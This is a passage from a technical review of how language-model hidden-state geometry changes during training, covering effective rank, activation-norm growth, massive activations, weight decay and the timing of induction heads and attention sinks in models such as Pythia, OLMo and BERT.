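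The account also doesn't include an expansion between the two stages. In their own runs, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino measured the stable rank of the attention weights, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank dropped sharply early in training and then gradually levelled off, while the effective rank of the hidden states rose and fell. The rank of the weights therefore doesn't reliably indicate the rank of the hidden states.

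### Shared meaning before separate labels

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, consider resemblance between inputs, which Li and colleagues' toy model leaves out. They trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest, each input names a shade of red or blue and a variety of one of four shapes, and the label is the combination, such as "red circle". The eight labels themselves do not indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

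Early in training, the final-layer vectors nevertheless grouped by shared colour and shape. Later this grouping weakened, and the vectors moved towards an arrangement in which all eight labels are equally far apart. Theorists call this arrangement neural collapse, although its effective rank is higher than that of the earlier grouping. If the similarities between vectors exactly matched the number of shared attributes, the centred vectors would have eigenvalues in the proportions 4, 2, 2 and 2, and an effective rank of 3.8. With eight equally separated labels, they would have seven equal eigenvalues and an effective rank of 7.

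The early grouping doesn't need attention or depth. Zhao and colleagues found it in a model that adds up one vector for each input token and scales the sum to length 1. Two inputs that both contain "dark red" share a vector, so a training step that moves one input's representation also moves the other's. Without the scaling, the model kept the grouping by attributes and never separated the labels equally.

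This account could explain the expansion in language models as the gradual separation of contexts that share some meaning but lead to different next words. It doesn't explain the contraction. It also comes from models trained for 10,000 passes over the same few hundred or thousand examples. Most language models train on most of their text about once, so they may never reach the stage at which the labels dominate.

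The two accounts differ on the effect of having too few dimensions. In the colour-and-shape language, the early grouping and the later separation were both clearest in the largest models, which had 64 dimensions for eight labels. In a harder language with nested phrases and 16 labels, models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the early grouping. A shortage of dimensions seems to hold back the expansion in this harder language, while in Li and colleagues' toy model it causes the later contraction.

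Training small byte-level language models could test the toy model's prediction directly. Because these models have only 256 possible outputs, one with 1,024 dimensions would have no bottleneck, while one with 64 would have a severe one, even on the same text. If contraction has the same cause in language models as in the toy model, effective rank should contract in the narrow model and keep rising or level off in the wide one.

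## Why do activation norms grow, and what do they do to the other statistics?

The top-direction share, participation ratio and effective rank stay the same if every hidden state grows by the same factor, but a few very long states can change all three. Interpreting a curve of any of these statistics therefore requires knowing how the states' lengths grow and whether they grow evenly.

Growth across layers is separate from growth across training steps. Within one forward pass, the norm of the residual stream usually increases from earlier to later layers. During training, the norm of the hidden state at a fixed layer can also increase between checkpoints.

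### Growth across layers

Each block adds an update *uᵢ* to the stream. Leaving aside the starting vector, the squared length after all the updates is

$$\Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|u_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

Pythia 410M has 24 layers and therefore 48 updates. If every update had length 1 and was at right angles to all the others, the second sum would be zero and the stream would reach a length of √48, or about 6.9. An average cosine of 0.1 between updates would raise the length to about 16.5, and it would be 48 if all the updates pointed the same way. Updates that point against the stream shorten it.

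In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) compared sixteen open models with the case where layers' updates are at right angles to each other. They found that the updates of different layers are correlated, but their similarity measure ignores rotations. Two layers can arrange a set of texts in the same pattern while their updates point in unrelated directions, so this correlation does not determine how fast the residual stream's norm grows.

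In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) treat the growth of activation norms with depth as a general property of the residual stream, but this growth isn't always steady. In most of the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined, the average norm of ordinary tokens starts to rise about halfway through the network. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with large norms. The norms of all tokens except the first then fall, and they recover in the late layers.

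The first token often behaves very differently from other tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced them to the feed-forward blocks, although they grew in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B.

When one coordinate is a thousand times larger than the typical one, the length of the whole vector grows by a much smaller factor. If one of 2,048 coordinates is 1,000 and the others are 1, the vector's length is about 1,001, which is about 22 times the length of a vector with every coordinate at 1 (about 45). Gahtan and colleagues measured the length of the first token's vector relative to those of the other tokens and found peak ratios from 1.5 in OLMo-2 7B to 310 in Llama-3.1-8B.

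The low ratios in OLMo-2 may come from its normalisation of block outputs. A small experiment by Gahtan and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, which normalises both the inputs and the outputs of its blocks. Averaged over three seeds, the first token's activation norm reached 1.5 times that of the other tokens with output normalisation, and 5.5 times without it. The runs used only a few hundred million tokens, so they can't show how large the difference would become in a full pretraining run.

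### Growth across training steps

The early evidence is about weights. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) measured the norm of the weight vector in 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model from Google. The norm grew almost exactly as the square root of the number of training steps, and it grew faster in later layers.

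If each optimiser step has about the same size and is perpendicular to the current weights, the squared lengths add, as they do for perpendicular updates in the residual stream, and the weight norm grows as √*t*. Merrill and colleagues found that the cosine between each step and the weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero. Steps that pointed along the weights would have made the norm grow much faster. In preliminary tests on small models, the norm kept growing under ordinary amounts of weight decay.

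In longer runs, weight decay eventually stops this growth. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, describe a balance between decay and noise in the gradients. With learning rate η, decay coefficient λ and random steps of size η*s*, the squared length of a weight matrix changes per step by roughly

$$\Delta \|W\|^2 \approx \eta^2 s^2 - 2\eta\lambda \|W\|^2$$

The weight norm ‖W‖ stops changing when it is proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. To test this, Velikanov and colleagues fed purely random gradients to the optimiser and compared the result with a real run. The norm of the real output matrix matched the simulation when decay was strong and stayed close to it when decay was weak, so the norm depended mostly on the training settings and very little on the text.

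They then gave each matrix its own learnable scale. In these models, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks kept growing in the later stages of training, at widths from 128 to 4,096. The embeddings grew too, but the scores for the vocabulary levelled off. Compared with a model without learned scales, outputs grew most in the later layers, perhaps because a later update has to turn a longer residual stream. An update of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns it by 27 degrees if the stream has length 2, but by only 3 degrees if it has length 20.

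Velikanov and colleagues attribute the growth over time to drift. Multiplying the embeddings and all block outputs by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged, so the loss doesn't penalize this growth. A very light decay on the learned scales suppressed the drift. In a standard model, the balance between noise and decay already limits the size of the weights, so these curves don't show that activations in Pythia or OLMo-2 must keep growing.

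### Why length costs so little

In most transformers, each block normalises its input, so multiplying a hidden state by *c* leaves the block's output unchanged. Differentiating this gives the effect on the gradient:

$$L(cx) = L(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla L(cx) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(x)$$

A state ten times as long receives a gradient one tenth as large through that block, because the same sideways move turns it by a smaller angle. Moving a vector of length 10 sideways by 1 turns it by 5.7 degrees, while the same move turns a vector of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. The gradient also has no component along the vector itself, so the loss does not directly push the state to grow or shrink.

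The residual stream's norm is not completely free to change. Doubling the stream at one layer halves the influence of every later update, unless those updates double too. Very large values also cause rounding errors in low-precision training formats. In OLMo-2, the blocks receive the stream without normalisation, so its norm affects what they compute.

The smaller gradient may be useful. Chen, Lin and Yao suggested earlier in 2026 that the first token collects gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it, and that a large norm keeps the total under control. When they weakened the gradients that flow through the attention values, massive activations shrank while attention sinks remained. But McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) point out in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that this explains only a minimum size for the activation. It includes no mechanism that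 would stop the activation from growing further or make it decline.

McClendon and colleagues tested the inverse relation between a token's size and its gradient by removing large coordinates from the first token one at a time. The product of the two stayed nearly constant whichever coordinate they removed. But removing even the largest one changed the token's size by only about 5 per cent, so the test covers a narrow range. The results support their view that the size of the whole token matters more than any single coordinate.

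### The life of a massive activation

McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model for 40,000 steps and analysed public Pythia checkpoints to follow massive activations from the start of training. Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed. In three Pythia 410M runs that differed only in their seed, the three largest activations at the sink token were in coordinates 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Anyone who wants to exclude these coordinates has to find them separately for each run.

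The leading coordinates settle early in a run. In the standard Pythia 410M run, the final top three coordinates were the top three from about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the small model, coordinate 221 led first, then 308, then 207, which kept the lead from about step 5,000.

The sink token's representation kept changing after that. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 in Pythia 410M, the share of its squared norm in the top three coordinates rose from 55 to 99 per cent, while its norm peaked and then declined. Other large coordinates shrank one after another. The three that stayed large are partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing one of them reduced attention to the first token by at most 0.015, while removing all three reduced it by 0.08. McClendon and colleagues could not find what determines which coordinates stay large.

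Researchers usually track a massive activation by dividing the largest coordinate by the median one, but this ratio can be misleading. In layer 5 of the small model, the ratio rose steadily to about 400, even though the largest coordinate peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, because the median was shrinking faster. For example, if the largest coordinate falls from 200 to 160 while the median falls from 1 to 0.4, the ratio doubles from 200 to 400.

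Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues had fitted this ratio in 188 layers of the Pythia models in 2025, using a curve with five parameters:

$$r(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x} \ln x + K, \qquad x = \tau t + t_0$$

The logarithm produces a fast rise that slows down, and the exponential eventually brings the curve back towards the baseline *K*. The ratio peaks where *x* ln *x* = 1/κ, so with a small κ the peak may lie beyond the end of the run. The average fit was very good (*R*² = 0.984), but a smooth curve with one bend is fairly easy to fit with five parameters. The formula also doesn't identify the cause of the bend. For layer 5 of the small model, it fits the rising ratio with an *R*² of 0.999, although the activation itself rises and falls.

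### Weight decay and the turning point

To find the cause, McClendon and colleagues took a checkpoint of the small model from near the peak and continued training for 8,000 steps, with and without weight decay. The runs used the same batches and saved optimiser state. Without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With it, the median fell by 11 per cent at a constant learning rate and by 18 per cent when the learning rate followed its usual downward schedule. So weight decay causes the fall after the peak in this model, and the learning-rate schedule makes it larger.

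This is good causal evidence, because only one setting changed, but it comes from one small model. The 11 and 18 per cent figures are for the median coordinate. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate. The measurements come from the sink token, so they don't directly show that the vectors of ordinary tokens get shorter. The researchers also switched off decay for the whole model, including the matrix that embeds tokens and computes their output scores, so the experiment doesn't show which weights matter.

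Their explanation of the peak is a balance between growth and decay. Let *w* be the weights that write the massive coordinate into the residual stream, and let *D* be the strength with which the optimiser pushes *w* outwards. In each step,

$$\Delta \|w\| \approx \eta\,(D - \lambda \|w\|)$$

The weights grow as long as *D* exceeds the pull of decay. If the push weakens in proportion to 1/‖w‖, so that *D* = *c*/‖w‖, the two are equal when

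$$\|w\| = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

If the activation is proportional to these weights, its peak scales as λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling the decay λ halves the peak. Across decay values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the measured exponent was between −0.51 and −0.57, depending on how it was estimated. Each doubling of the decay also made the peak come earlier by about the same number of steps. With no decay, the activation did not peak before the end of the run.

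The exponent doesn't independently confirm the theory, because McClendon and colleagues used it to choose how the push weakens. A better check is that the weights grew as √*t* before the peak, as a push proportional to 1/‖w‖ implies.

Random steps would also produce these two patterns. In the noise balance of Velikanov and colleagues, the length grows as √*t* at first and its final value is proportional to λ^(−1/2). With noise, however, the final length is proportional to √(η/λ), while a steady push gives √(*c*/λ), which doesn't depend on the learning rate η unless *c* does. Repeating the decay experiment at several constant learning rates could distinguish the two explanations.

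Some evidence already points to a steady push. McClendon and colleagues averaged gradients over 200 batches at three Pythia 410M checkpoints and rescaled them roughly as Adam does. The resulting push on the weights behind large coordinates was stronger than weight decay, while the push for randomly chosen coordinates was close to zero. Before rescaling, the gradients were about a hundred times too weak to resist decay, so the optimiser seems to be essential for keeping these activations large.

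The balance does not explain why the massive activation declines after its peak. At a weight decay of 0.1, the length of the weights behind the activation kept rising, from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation per unit of weight length fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the activation shrank by about 19 per cent. Weight decay is necessary for the decline in this model, but it doesn't act simply by shrinking those weights, and the mechanism is unknown.

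### One long token in the spectrum

Suppose a text has 2,048 tokens whose hidden states are all at right angles to each other, and every state except the first has length 1. The table shows how the statistics change as the first state gets longer. The values are for uncentred data, but centring would hardly change them.

| Length of first token | Top-direction share | Participation ratio | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | Effective rank (singular values) |
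|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 4.7% | 383 | 1,730 | 2,030 |
| 100 | 83% | 1.5 | 5.8 | 1,730 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.0 | 1.03 | 316 |

When the first token has length 100, it contributes 10,000 of the 12,047 units of squared length, or 83 per cent. The participation ratio drops from 2,048 to 1.5, although the other 2,047 tokens are unchanged. The two formulas known as RankMe give values that differ by a factor of 300, because the version based on singular values does not square the lengths. The mean cosine is zero in every row. TwoNN would change very little, because the long token supplies only one of the 2,048 distance ratios.

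Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token, *R* the total squared length of the others, and α the fraction of *R* that lies along the first token's direction. The largest principal direction captures at least as much squared length as any other direction, including that of the first token, so

$$\text{top-direction share} \geq \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

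In 100 texts run through Pythia 410M, this lower limit was almost equal to the measured share in the middle layers, so the first token's large norm accounts for nearly all of the dominant direction there. In six models, the first token's norm jumped in the same layers where the entropy of the spectrum dropped (the changes had an average correlation of −0.9). Near the output, the norms of ordinary tokens caught up and the entropy recovered.

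How much this matters depends on the model. The next table uses the ratios from Gahtan and colleagues. The last two columns are simple calculations that assume all the other tokens have the same norm.

| Model | Peak length ratio of first token | Its share of squared length, 128-token text | Its share, 2,048-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 1.5 | 2% | 0.1% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 2.7 | 5% | 0.4% |
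| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.4 | 8% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11 | 49% | 6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 25 | 83% | 23% |
| Pythia 410M | 42 | 93% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 203 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 99.9% | 98% |

A comparison of Pythia with OLMo-2 could therefore show a large difference in anisotropy that comes entirely from first tokens. Text length matters too, because a sample of the same size contains more first tokens when the texts are shorter. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report even larger ratios, of a thousand or more. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that some software puts a special start marker before the text and some doesn't.

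A single token with a very large norm could also explain why the middle layers appear low-dimensional. Simple classifiers often work best on hidden states from these layers, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression helps them. But if the compression comes from one large-norm token, the states of the other tokens may not be compressed at all. Cheng and colleagues kept only the last token of each sequence and found that intrinsic dimension was highest in roughly the same part of the network. Their result is compatible with the compression result because the two describe different tokens.

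The same problem affects curves over training. Massive first tokens appear in Pythia by step 1,000, at about the time attention sinks form. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues can't date the onset more precisely because they used a single prompt and no checkpoints between steps 1 and 1,000. In any sample that includes first tokens, the top-direction share would rise over this interval even if nothing else changed.

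Massive activations should affect the intrinsic-dimension curves of Razzhigaev and colleagues much less, since these come from TwoNN. The three phases of effective rank that Li and colleagues found are also fairly unlikely to be affected, because they kept only last tokens. However, massive activations sometimes occur on punctuation, and many texts end with a full stop. Plotting the norms of the sampled vectors would show whether this is a problem.

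### Controls

The simplest remedy is to exclude first tokens and any others with extreme activation norms from the sample, as Song and colleagues did.

Another option is to scale every hidden state to length 1 before computing the spectrum. This discards real differences in length between ordinary tokens, but the normalisation at the start of the next block discards them too, so the rescaled spectrum is closer to what that block receives. The block's learned scale shrinks large coordinates further. In the small model of McClendon and colleagues, this scale was 0.69 for the massive coordinate and about 1.25 for a typical one.

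Removing the largest principal direction also corrects for a single token with a large norm, but it discards any real dominant direction too. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead changed the model, blocking what the first feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. The normalised entropy in the later layers then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. This shows that the massive activation causes the compression. The experiment doesn't measure the spectrum of the other tokens in the original model, because their hidden states may change when the attention sinks disappear.

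Gahtan and colleagues compared several controls for a different statistic, effective depth, which uses the similarity between layers to estimate how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. For each of 10,000 passages, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens at each layer, so a first token with a large norm can dominate the average. They report how far each model falls below the value for updates at right angles. Gemma 3 12B was the only model above that value, by 17 per cent. After they scaled every token's hidden state to norm 1, Gemma was 34 per cent below, and Llama-3.1-8B moved from 24 to 41 per cent below. OLMo-2 7B, whose first token has a norm hardly larger than the rest, stayed at 41 per cent below.

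They also tried using only the second token of each passage. This changed the result for Qwen3.5 9B from 41 to 16 per cent below, although its first token's vector is only 3.4 times as long as the others. The second token has only one token of context before it, so it differs from an average token in much more than vector length. Keeping all tokens except the first would be a cleaner control.

Their results for Pythia 1.4B suggest how a token with a large norm could create a trend over training. With ordinary averaging, the model went from 44 per cent below the reference after 2 billion training tokens to 26 per cent below after 300 billion. But when they rescaled the token representations of the finished model, it was 42 per cent below. Most of the apparent change could therefore come from the growing first token. The OLMo-2 models, which have no such token, stayed near 40 per cent below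 throughout. Rescaling the representations at earlier Pythia checkpoints would test this explanation.

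## Do the turning points coincide with the formation of circuits?

A circuit is a small group of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that together do an identifiable job. In Pythia, the most studied circuit appears by about step 1,000, as do massive activations and attention sinks. Several changes in the geometry happen at about the same time, but there is little evidence so far that the circuit causes them.

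### Dating the induction circuit

The induction circuit continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Marta Quill" and later reaches "Marta" again, the circuit raises the probability of "Quill". The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's hidden state, so the state at "Quill" records that "Marta" came before it. An induction head in a later layer then attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token there.

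Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads appeared within a short stretch of training, during which the loss curve showed a small bump and models became much better at using earlier text. Their in-context learning score is the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th. This difference depends on everything that helps a model with long texts, so the score alone isn't enough to determine when the heads formed.

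The prefix-matching score uses the attention pattern directly. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, feed a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. For each token in the second copy, they record how much attention a head pays to the token that came next in the first copy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

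Here *r'ᵢ* is the *i*-th token of the second copy and *a* is the attention weight. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

In seven Pythia models, the average score of the top 2 per cent of heads rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found nearly the same timing using much more closely spaced checkpoints. In most of the model sizes they studied, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, or about step 950.

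Yin and Steinhardt also measured when function-vector heads emerge. These heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To identify them, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. The heads emerged around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Many had first scored highly as induction heads.

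Function-vector heads seem to matter more than induction heads for learning from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt this ability about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept. So a geometric turning point at step 16,000 would be at least as interesting as one at step 1,000. Both step numbers are rough because they come from only eight checkpoints per model.

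### Pythia on one timeline

Two more studies help date the circuit. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated how giving one token more weight in training would change the loss on another. Among tokens that complete repeated patterns, this influence began to shift at step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then fell. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Hengyu Li, 2026) examined 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M, and in both models the previous-token score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000.

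The most precise new date for a geometric turning point concerns the unembedding matrix. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) described all its rows at 32 checkpoints with one shared set of directions. Six kinds of change, such as the rotation of these directions, coincided most strongly between steps 512 and 1,600 in Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B.

| Step | Tokens | Circuits | Geometry and settings |
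|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.3B | influence between repeated patterns starts to shift | |
| 256 to 512 | 0.5B to 1.1B | | abrupt shift in how layers change hidden states (1.4B) |
| 512 to 1,000 | 1.1B to 2.1B | previous-token heads form (160M, 410M) | TwoNN dimension drops sharply (410M, 1.4B, 6.9B) |
| about 1,000 | 2.1B | induction heads form | massive activations present (410M, 6.9B) |
| 512 to 1,600 | 1.1B to 3.4B | | unembedding matrix reorganises |
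| 1,430 | 3.0B | | warmup ends, at about the end of the collapse in effective rank |
| 950 to 3,800 | 2B to 8B | name-mover heads form | |
| about 16,000 | 34B | function-vector heads emerge | |
| about 30,000 | 63B | influence between repeated patterns peaks | |

Name-mover heads complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by copying the right name, "Mary". The dates of their formation come from Tigges and colleagues.

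Around the time induction heads form, Pythia's public checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Within this range, the previous-token and induction heads form, the TwoNN dimension drops, the unembedding matrix reorganises and warmup ends, so the public checkpoints can't establish the full order of these events. There is also no checkpoint at step 1,600, so that step is only an approximate end for that window.

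Neither the formation of function-vector heads nor the peak in influence matches a dated turning point in the geometry. The change from expansion to contraction in effective rank may correspond to the formation of these heads, since both come well after the early collapse. But the heads' scores rise gradually over most of the run, so there is no sharp event to compare with that change.

Warmup could explain some of the early agreement, because the learning rate affects every part of the model at once. He and colleagues tested this for the unembedding matrix in models with 31 million parameters. The directions they tracked typically peaked at step 64, even when they halved the warmup from 1,430 to 715 steps. But the test could easily have missed an effect. Raising the matrix's own learning rate fourfold moved the peak only from step 64 to step 32, and halving the warmup only doubles the learning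 rate at step 64. If the peak shifts with the learning rate in the same way, doubling the rate would move it to about step 45, which lies between two checkpoints.

OLMo-2 7B offers a little more evidence against warmup as the cause. Its unembedding matrix changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, long after its 2,000-step warmup ended, though this result could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The same study also found that at step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states whether a sentence needed a singular or a plural verb, but the model's own choices were at chance. Dating a circuit by the model's output, such as its loss or in-context learning score, can therefore give a date that is too late. The prefix-matching score avoids this problem because it doesn't use the unembedding matrix.

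### Signs of a circuit before it forms

Xu looked for precursors in individual heads of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu reports using 30 checkpoints, ten per model, but the limitations section lists only eight for OLMoE. Each test sequence contains a random pair of tokens, A and B, among random filler, with A repeated later. Xu collects each head's output at the second A and computes the effective rank of these outputs across 2,000 sequences, calling it the participation ratio. Induction selectivity is the head's attention to B divided by its average attention to other positions. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit when this ratio exceeds 50.

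The results for one head in Pythia 1B show the pattern:

| Step | Tokens | Effective rank of the head's output | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13B | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54B | 27 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07B | 13 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.3B | 48 | 172 |
| 10,000 | 21B | 36 | 151 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 28 | 182 |

Effective rank was already high at step 256, while selectivity first exceeded 50 at step 3,000, after about 12 times as many tokens. In all ten induction heads that Xu sampled from the three models, effective rank was high by the checkpoint where the head formed.

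Much of the twelvefold lead comes from the choice of checkpoints. Xu skipped Pythia's public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 in this analysis. In a separate check in the same study, Xu found a head with a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000. If it was the same head, the lead was at most fourfold. The "at or before" criterion also counts a tie as a success. In OLMoE, at least one of the final induction heads had already formed by the first public checkpoint, so the public checkpoints could not show an earlier rise.

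To count as a precursor of induction heads, the rise in effective rank must also be absent, or at least weaker, in heads that never become induction heads. Xu did not make this comparison, but the other results suggest that the rise is common. The sink heads shown had a rise in effective rank two to four checkpoints before they became sinks. When Xu sorted all heads by effective rank accumulated over training, sink heads and general-purpose heads in the first two layers ranked above the induction heads. Xu therefore treats the measure as a sign that a head is specialising, but not of which function it will take on.

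There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose attention passes on a 256-dimensional vector from each token, made up of a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 1. An untrained head averages over about 250 tokens, so the random parts nearly cancel and its outputs are almost the same for every sequence, with an effective rank of about 1.05. If the head attends to a single token instead, the random part keeps its full length and the effective rank is about 32. This holds whether the token is B, the previous token or any other token that varies between sequences.

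Pythia 1B has 128 heads, and only three are in its final induction circuit. If effective rank also rose by step 256 in half of the others, about 65 heads would show the rise, and only three of them would be in the circuit. Xu computed effective rank for every head, so counting the heads that actually show the rise would not require running the models again.

Hengyu Li looked for a precursor in the weights and did not find one. An attention head scores a pair of tokens through a single matrix *M*, which combines its query and key weights:

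$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^{\top} M x_j, \qquad M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

Pythia encodes position by rotating parts of the queries and keys through angles that depend on each token's position. A previous-token head uses these rotations to distinguish the previous token from the next one, which leaves a recognisable pattern in its weights. In the fully trained models, this pattern is much stronger in previous-token heads than in most other heads.

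Before the circuit formed, the future previous-token head did not stand out. At step 512, when its behaviour had already begun to change, it ranked in roughly the bottom 4 per cent of heads for attention to the previous token, so choosing the highest-ranked heads at that point would have missed it. By step 1,000 it was in the top 10 per cent. Li wrote down the question before downloading any checkpoints, which makes the negative result more credible.

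The median of a related spectral measure over all heads fell from 0.61 to about 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other. Most of the fall came later still, after 4 billion tokens, when the circuit was already in place. A turning point in an average over heads could therefore come well after a particular circuit forms.

The negative result is compatible with Xu's. A head's output depends on all the layers below it as well as on its own weights, so the output can change before those weights do. Li also trained two-layer models with a penalty that suppressed the rotational pattern. The circuit still formed, about 1.4 times later than without the penalty, and its previous-token head had a different spectrum. So the same circuit can have different spectral signatures.

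### Induction heads and attention sinks

In the two OLMo models, Xu found that induction heads appeared long before attention sinks had spread through the network. OLMo 1B had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens, but the share of its heads that were sinks did not reach half until 264 billion. For OLMoE, the figures are 20 billion and 419 billion. Xu summarises the gap as a factor of 10 to 20 in tokens.

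The size of the gap is uncertain because the checkpoints are far apart. In OLMo 1B, the third induction head appeared somewhere between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and sinks became the majority between 117 and 264 billion, so the ratio of the second token count to the first could be anywhere from 5 to 26. In OLMoE the ratio is at least 5, with no upper limit, because the induction heads may have formed long before the first checkpoint.

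The comparison also uses a much stricter standard for sinks, because it dates induction heads from when there are three of them but sinks from when half of all heads are sinks. In OLMoE, 3.5 per cent of heads were already sinks at 20 billion tokens, the same checkpoint at which Xu first found induction heads. For OLMo 1B, Xu dates the first sink to 10 billion tokens in one place but lists none at 52 billion in another. The evidence therefore supports a long delay before sinks become widespread, but not before the first ones appear.

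A statistic computed on a whole layer is much more likely to reflect the spread of sinks than the formation of induction circuits. The induction circuits contain three to six heads, while 52 to 81 per cent of heads in the finished models are sinks. In OLMo 1B, sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent of heads between two neighbouring checkpoints. By the second checkpoint, most heads were sinks in every layer from the third to the fifteenth of 16.

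This makes OLMo 1B a better test case than Pythia. In Pythia 1B, the first induction heads and the first 10 per cent of sinks both appear between steps 512 and 3,000 in Xu's sample. In OLMo 1B, a turning point in effective rank near 23 billion tokens would make induction a plausible cause, while one between 117 and 264 billion would suggest sinks. Li, Agrawal and colleagues' effective-rank curves for OLMo come from OLMo-2, a different set of runs, so they can't be used to tell which cause is more likely.

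### How much can a few heads change a layer?

Suppose the hidden states at some layer spread evenly over 100 directions. A new induction head then adds an output with 1 per cent of the total variance, spread over 48 directions that the layer did not use before. Effective rank rises from 100 to about 105 and the participation ratio to about 102. Even if the head's output were much larger, effective rank could not exceed 148. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found a two- to threefold expansion, so the direct output of one such head can't account for it.

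The real effect is probably smaller on ordinary text. An induction head has something to copy only when the current token has occurred before, and its output may largely overlap with directions already in use.

An induction head's indirect effect could be larger than its direct effect, since later layers build on its output. Researchers could measure this by switching off the induction heads at step 2,000 and recomputing the spectrum in every later layer. If the spectrum hardly changed, the circuit could not be maintaining the new geometry.

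*Embryology of a Language Model* shows how a dominant direction can hide a circuit. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each token in context, they computed one number per head, measuring how changes in that head's weights relate to the loss on that token. The largest principal direction of these 16 numbers accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variance at step 900 and 95.2 per cent at the end. It mostly reflected whether the heads as a group promoted or suppressed the token.

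The induction circuit's formation was visible along the second direction, where repeated patterns separated from other tokens. The top direction's share fell by less than four percentage points over the whole period, and other developments contributed to that fall. These vectors are not hidden states, but a single summary number would also obscure changes in the smaller directions of any other spectrum that one direction dominates. A researcher who already knows which tokens involve the circuit can look for them in the smaller directions, but the summary number does not show where to look.

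### A masked model with a later transition

The best case for a link between circuits and geometry comes from BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained three BERT models with different random seeds and tracked attention heads that attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. For each type of relation, they picked the best head and counted how often it attended most strongly to the right word.

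The loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of this drop, attention to grammatical relations rose abruptly. Slightly later, the models began to prefer correct sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" to versions with "himself". The TwoNN dimension fell steeply just before the first of these two changes, rose between them, and declined after the second.

Warmup had ended at step 10,000, so it can't have caused these turning points directly. The abrupt changes in loss, attention and grammar also remained when Chen and colleagues measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by training steps, so a burst of unusually large steps can't explain them. In Pythia, however, the sharp drop in TwoNN dimension happens during warmup. The previous-token head appears in the same interval, which is at least compatible with the order seen in BERT.

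However, Chen and colleagues computed dimension only for the marker that BERT places at the start of every text, and they used cosine distance to do so. Ordinary words may follow a different curve. The loss was also falling rapidly at the time, so many parts of the model besides the grammatical heads were probably changing.

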